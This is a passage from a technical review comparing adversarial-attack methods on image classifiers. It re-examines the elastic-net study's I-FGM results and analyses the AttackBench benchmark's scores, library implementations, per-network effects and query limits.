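The two studies used different samples of images and separately trained copies of a similar network. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave almost the same distance in both, which suggests the tests were about equally hard. I-FGM needed a much larger change to the images in the elastic-net study than in the other, and the most obvious explanation is that its runs were shorter there.

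The paper describes clipping each I-FGM perturbation to the ε-ball, but in the L1 and L2 versions, Sharma and Carlini's code rescales the perturbation to length exactly ε after every step. The first step has length ε/10, and the code stretches it to the full budget. The remaining nine steps can then only turn the perturbation gradually away from the direction of the first gradient.

If the first gradient points in one direction and the next nine all point in a second direction at right angles to it, ordinary I-FGM moves 0.1ε in the first direction and 0.9ε in the second. With the rescaling, the L2 attack ends up about 0.71ε along each, so the first gradient has as much effect as the other nine together. This could make I-FGM behave more like single-step FGM. But the code also computes every later gradient at the full distance from the original, where it may be more relevant to the final image.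 DDN also rescales its perturbation at every step and works well, so the net effect is hard to predict.

This code returns only the final image of each run, but that probably mattered less. Under L∞, the image halfway through a ten-step run is what a five-step attack with half the budget would produce, and the grid already includes a ten-step attack at about that budget. Under L1 and L2, the rescaling gives the perturbation the same size at every step, before the final clipping. Saving the intermediate images could still have turned some failures into successes, in runs that reached the target class and then left it.

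The effect of longer runs on the study's conclusions would depend on the norm. For the hardest MNIST targets, I-FGM's L∞ distance was 25% smaller in Carlini and Wagner's study than in the elastic-net study. If longer runs reduced I-FGM-L2's distance by the same proportion, it would fall from 3.60 to about 2.69, almost level with the Carlini–Wagner attack's 2.64, so the L2 ranking on MNIST is uncertain. On ImageNet with random targets, I-FGM-L2's distance would still be about two and a half times the Carlini–Wagner attack's after a 25% reduction.

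EAD's lead in L1 is more secure. With the same 25% reduction, I-FGM-L1's distance for the hardest MNIST targets would fall from 53.0 to about 39.6, compared with 25.5 for EAD under the elastic-net rule and 22.1 under the L1 rule. EAD would very likely still have won in L1, but its margin on MNIST would have been smaller than the published one.

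## What comparisons at equal cost have found

The elastic-net study did not settle how well I-FGM would perform with longer runs. The best evidence comes from AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2025. AttackBench limited every attack to 2,000 queries per image and, for fixed-budget attacks, searched over ε separately for each image.

### What AttackBench tested

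Cinà and colleagues took about 20 attacks and collected versions of them from six public libraries and from the original authors' code. This gave 102 implementations, counting a version once for each norm it supports: six for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. They ran all of them, untargeted, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and five networks:

- one without a defence;
- one with a certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations;
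- two that other researchers had trained on adversarial examples, in 2019 and 2023;
- one whose defence obfuscates gradients, making them a poor guide for an attack.

The ImageNet experiments used 5,000 images and four networks, three of them hardened. To save computation, they left out many attack implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10, leaving 35.

The paper gives a total of 815 experiments, but its figures account for only 650: 510 from running 102 implementations on five networks, and 140 from running 35 on four. The discrepancy doesn't affect the scores, which are averages over the networks.

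Apart from shortening the Carlini–Wagner attack to fit the limit, Cinà and colleagues kept each implementation's default settings.

### Fixed-budget attacks with a search

AttackBench gives optimality scores as percentages, so 97.5% means a score of 0.975, not a success rate. The table shows the CIFAR-10 scores for the best attack of each kind and for the two simple baselines. AttackBench lists I-FGM as BIM, and its L1 and L2 scores here are averages of the per-network results in the extended version of the paper.

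| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack | I-FGM | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | APGDt, 97.6% | 94.6% | 62.9% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% | 88.3% | 37.9% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% | 56.4% | 28.0% |

APGDt runs APGD against several target classes and keeps the best result. APGD-ℓ1 is a version of APGD for the L1 norm. Plain APGD scored 97.5% under L∞, almost the same as APGDt.

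Fixed-budget attacks took four of the top five places under L∞. I-FGM came third, ahead of every minimum-norm attack. On ImageNet, it scored 98.0% under L∞ (the best attack scored 99.2%) and 97.3% under L2 (the best scored 98.6%). I-FGM is therefore a strong baseline in these two norms when used with a search over ε and about 100 steps per run.

FGM scores low even with the same kind of search. Its 62.9% is the lowest score listed for any L∞ version, but all five libraries gave practically the same result. FGM eventually succeeded on 97.6% of images, so its low score comes mainly from needing larger perturbation budgets. It used 40 forward and 20 backward passes per image, and more would hardly have helped.

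In the elastic-net study, I-FGM-L2 needed larger changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack. But on AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 network, I-FGM scored 97.4% under L2 and the best Carlini–Wagner version scored 96.0%. This fits the suspicion that ten steps were too few for I-FGM in the elastic-net study, but two other differences could also explain the result. AttackBench gave the Carlini–Wagner attack far fewer iterations than usual. Its attacks were also untargeted, which is closest to the elastic-net study's easiest-target case, where I-FGM was only 7% behind on CIFAR-10.

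Under L1, the elastic-net attack kept its lead over I-FGM, with its best version scoring 70% against 56.4%. Longer runs are unlikely to close that gap, since Foolbox's I-FGM computed 200 gradients per image under L1, while its PGD computed 990 and scored only 55.6%. I-FGM-L1 was a weak baseline mainly because its steps don't suit the L1 norm. A fixed-budget attack with suitable steps can do well under L1, as APGD-ℓ1 did when it scored about 21 percentage points better than the elastic-net attack.

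### How much one network matters

The extended version of AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues list the scores for each CIFAR-10 network, shows how much these averages depend on the choice of networks. These are the L∞ scores:

| Network | APGD | I-FGM | FMN | FAB | FGM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.0% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 97.7% | 56.2% |
| Certified defence | 97.8% | 95.1% | 80.0% | 96.6% | 84.1% |
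| Adversarial training, 2019 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 98.4% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training, 2023 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 60.3% |
| Obfuscated gradients | 93.2% | 83.5% | 81.1% | 0.6% | 51.8% |
| Average | 97.5% | 94.6% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 62.9% |

About two-thirds of APGD's lead over I-FGM comes from the network with obfuscated gradients. On the other four, they average 98.6% and 97.5%.

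FAB, a minimum-norm attack, is affected much more. It averages 97.8% on the first four networks, slightly more than I-FGM, but almost completely fails to find small perturbations on the fifth. Its average over all five is therefore misleading for someone who only wants to attack ordinary or adversarially trained networks.

DDN and APGD tie at 92.9% in L2, but their results on individual networks also differ widely. DDN is ahead by 7.6 percentage points on the network with the certified defence, and APGD is ahead by 9.6 on the one with obfuscated gradients. Without that network, DDN would lead by 95.3% to 92.9%. Including it is reasonable, because attacks should work on unusual defences too, but one network in five is a large share for a defence of this kind.

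### The same attack in different libraries

The choice of library can matter more than the choice of attack. The next table compares the best and worst versions of five attacks under L2 on CIFAR-10, again averaged over the five networks. It leaves out versions that failed on many images.

| Attack | Best version | Worst version |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | Original code, 92.9% | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 71.5% |
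| FMN | Adversarial Library, 90.8% | Foolbox, 53.9% |
| I-FGM | Foolbox, 88.3% | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, 22.6% |
| PGD | TorchAttacks, 83.0% | Adversarial Library, 54.7% |
| FGM | Foolbox, 38.2% | CleverHans, 37.9% |

No library is a reliable choice for every attack. Foolbox has the best implementation of I-FGM but the worst of FMN, while Adversarial Library has the best implementation of FMN but the worst of PGD. Only FGM gives nearly the same result in every library, because it is too simple for implementations to differ much.

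The Toolbox's I-FGM scored lower than single-step FGM, although it computed about 780 gradients per image and FGM about 20. Cinà and colleagues don't explain this. The Toolbox's version may be an L∞ attack, which would do badly in an L2 test, but it appears only in the L2 results and not in the L∞ results. A paper that used this version as its L2 baseline could make almost any new attack look good.

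The largest gap between implementations that Cinà and colleagues discuss for CIFAR-10 is for APGD under L1. The original code scored 90.9%, while the Toolbox's version, which makes five random starts instead of one, scored about 26%. The extra starts probably don't explain the whole gap, because the Toolbox's APGD scored only about 20 percentage points lower than the original under L2 and L∞. The original code also uses a special version of APGD for L1, which the Toolbox appears to lack.

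On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞, while Adversarial Library's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy as its default loss and Adversarial Library uses a ratio of differences between logits.

The loss is a plausible cause, but the paper reports no test with the losses swapped. With cross-entropy, the original code scored 97.5% under L∞ on CIFAR-10, slightly more than Adversarial Library's version. It also had the best L1 score on ImageNet. The main results table groups the two L2 versions on ImageNet as giving similar results, which contradicts the gap of almost 60 percentage points in the text.

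Some implementations failed. The original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack, BB, crashed if any image in a batch was still correctly classified after the starting step, and Foolbox's L0 version of FMN crashed while bringing perturbations back within the budget. In the batched L∞ runs on the undefended network, TorchAttacks' APGD averaged one forward pass and no backward passes, and its 5.2% success rate was just the network's error rate on unperturbed images. When Cinà and colleagues attacked one image at a time, the TorchAttacks code matched the original APGD.

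The tables nevertheless list a score of 66.0% for that failed run. Under AttackBench's formula, an attack that never succeeds should score 0, so the scores of versions with low success rates may be unreliable. The leading attacks succeed on nearly every image, so the problem should not affect them.

Differences in code can also explain differences in speed. Under L1 on ImageNet, APGD scored 98.0% and PDPGD 97.3%, but APGD took about three times as long. Cinà and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to the original code and partly to the search over ε. In the L∞ test on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, both Adversarial Library's APGD and the original searched over ε, but Adversarial Library's version took 264 seconds and scored 97.9%, while the original took 712 seconds and scored 99.0%.

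### Are 100 steps per run enough?

AttackBench divides a fixed-budget attack's 2,000 queries among ten budgets, which leaves about 100 steps per run, a tenth of what a minimum-norm attack can use. Under L∞, the shorter runs seem to have done little harm. I-FGM scored at least 98% on three of the five CIFAR-10 networks, so longer runs could not have improved those scores by much.

Pintor and colleagues ran a test that avoids the division altogether. They compared FMN with PGD at one fixed budget per norm on two undefended ImageNet networks. Each attack had 1,000 forward passes, and PGD could use all of them at that budget. They also tuned both attacks on 20 separate images. The success rates were:

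| Norm and budget | ResNet-18: PGD | ResNet-18: FMN | VGG-16: PGD | VGG-16: FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 1.0 | 31.4% | 38.4% | 30.4% | 39.8% |
| L2, 0.15 | 61.7% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 66.2% |
| L∞, 0.0004 | 51.0% | 55.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% |

PGD did not have to run a search in this test, but it never beat FMN. Its disadvantage must have a cause other than the search, such as its loss or step size.

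Short runs may matter more under L0, where deciding which pixels to change is harder. AttackBench gave PGD-ℓ0 a score of 66.7%, but the attack had only about 90 steps at each budget. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues ran a different set of fixed-budget L0 attacks for up to 5,000 steps, and some were still improving well after 1,000 steps. AttackBench's score may therefore understate what PGD-ℓ0 can do.

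### Default settings

Default settings suit some attacks better than others. Croce and Hein designed APGD to need no tuning, while the best published results for FMN and BB come from trying several settings on each image.

One default setting can greatly change BB's results. BB needs a misclassified image to start from, and by default it searches for one itself. In AttackBench, Foolbox's BB succeeded on only 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under L∞ and had the lowest score in that norm, 32%. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues tested the same choice under L0. On one hardened CIFAR-10 network, BB succeeded on 14.7% of images with its default start and on all of them when given a misclassified starting image. With the supplied start, it changed a median of 16 input values, second only to the σ-zero attack's 11.

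Using each attack's default settings is a reasonable policy for a benchmark. It stops the organisers from spending more effort on the attacks they like, and many users run the defaults. The scores measure the programs as published, so they are weaker evidence about the underlying algorithms, especially for an attack whose default initialisation often fails.

### The attacks in the comparison

An optimality score means less when the pool of attacks is weak, and the L0 pool has only six implementations of five attacks. σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, but its own results set much of the standard it was scored against. The pool did not include BB or Sparse-RS, which were among σ-zero's strongest competitors in the paper *σ-zero*.

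Adding them would probably lower σ-zero's score a little but leave it in first place. In the 1,000-step tests in *σ-zero*, the attack's median perturbation was smaller than that of BB with a supplied starting image on all ten CIFAR-10 networks.

AttackBench's team also had a stake in some of the results. Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed also worked on DDN, which came first under L2, and Antonio Cinà, Maura Pintor and Battista Biggio also worked on σ-zero. The *σ-zero* paper cites AttackBench as further evidence for the attack. However, the leading attacks under L1 and L∞ came from other groups, and FMN, another attack by Pintor and Biggio, did not come first in any norm. The benchmark's code is public, so other researchers can check the rankings.

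AttackBench has no targeted attacks except those inside APGDt. In the elastic-net study, I-FGM-L2 fell further behind the Carlini–Wagner attack as the targets became harder. AttackBench's untargeted scores cannot show whether 100 steps per run would be enough to close that gap.

### Results at other query limits

In the *σ-zero* paper, Cinà and colleagues ran the minimum-norm attacks for both 100 and 1,000 steps, so their results show how the ranking changes at a limit below 2,000 queries. The table shows the median number of input values that three attacks changed on four CIFAR-10 networks. For these three, 100 steps take about 200 queries and 1,000 steps take about 2,000. BB started from a supplied misclassified image.

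| Network | Steps | σ-zero | BB | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 9 | 10 | 8 |
| Undefended | 1,000 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Hardened against L∞ attacks | 100 | 16 | 18 | 27 |
| Hardened against L∞ attacks | 1,000 | 11 | 16 | 26 |
| Hardened against L2 attacks | 100 | 21 | 19 | 36 |
| Hardened against L2 attacks | 1,000 | 15 | 17 | 33 |
| Hardened against L1 attacks | 100 | 43 | 37 | Infinite |
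| Hardened against L1 attacks | 1,000 | 32 | 34 | 52 |

After 1,000 steps, σ-zero has the smallest median on all four networks. After 100 steps, FMN has the smallest median on the undefended network, and BB has the smallest on two of the hardened ones. Across all ten CIFAR-10 networks in the study, BB's median after 100 steps is smaller than σ-zero's on five, larger on four and equal on one.

The result also depends on whether the attacks are limited by queries or by running time, because BB's steps are slow. On the network hardened against L1 attacks, 100 steps of BB took 0.40 seconds per image and changed a median of 37 values, while 1,000 steps of σ-zero took 0.43 seconds and changed a median of 32. So σ-zero does better on this network when each attack gets just under half a second per image, although BB does better when each gets about 200 queries.

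FMN failed on many images after 100 steps, which its medians don't show. Its success rate fell from 100% to 98.9% on the undefended network, but to 80.7%, 71.3% and 43.9% on the three hardened ones, in the order of the table. σ-zero and BB still succeeded on every image.

This seems to conflict with the results of Pintor and colleagues, who found that FMN usually needs fewer than 100 forward passes to come within 10% of its final distance. Part of the explanation is that they kept the best of several runs for each image, and half of those runs started from an image the model already misclassified, so they were successful from the start. Cinà and colleagues used the default settings, with which FMN can run out of steps before it finds any adversarial example.

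How quickly FMN converges also depends on the norm. On one hardened MNIST network, Pintor and colleagues found that it needed 10 forward passes to come within 10% of its final distance under L∞, 82 under L0 and 363 under L1. A limit of 100 passes would be more than enough under L∞ but much too low under L1.

At higher limits, the advantage can move to slower attacks. In *σ-zero*, Cinà and colleagues repeated their comparison with fixed-budget attacks at five times the number of steps. Sparse-RS makes no backward passes, so they always gave it twice as many steps as σ-zero. On the network hardened against L∞ attacks, the success rates with a budget of 24 input values were:

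| Attack | 1,000 steps (2,000 for Sparse-RS) | 5,000 steps (10,000 for Sparse-RS) |
|---|---|---|
| σ-zero | 77.1% | 80.9% |
| Sparse-RS | 72.5% | 82.9% |

On this network, Sparse-RS trails σ-zero at the lower limit and leads at the higher one. Sparse-RS overtook σ-zero on only this one of the seven hardened CIFAR-10 networks tested at both limits, but the extra steps helped it more on all seven, raising its success rate by 5.5 to 13.3 percentage points, compared with 1.4 to 4.3 for σ-zero. At AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries, σ-zero is close to its final result, while Sparse-RS is still improving.

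### Later work on the protocol

*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a 2025 follow-up by members of the AttackBench team, recommends σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD as the most consistent attacks. It also advises researchers to check an implementation carefully before using it to evaluate a model, because small details such as the number of restarts can greatly change the result.

In 2026, Scionis and colleagues kept AttackBench's way of scoring attacks but disputed its equal query limits, so they divided one total number of queries among the attacks in their ensembles. Their objection is sensible if the aim is to test a defence as thoroughly as possible, but giving two attacks the same limit is still the more direct way to find out which is stronger.
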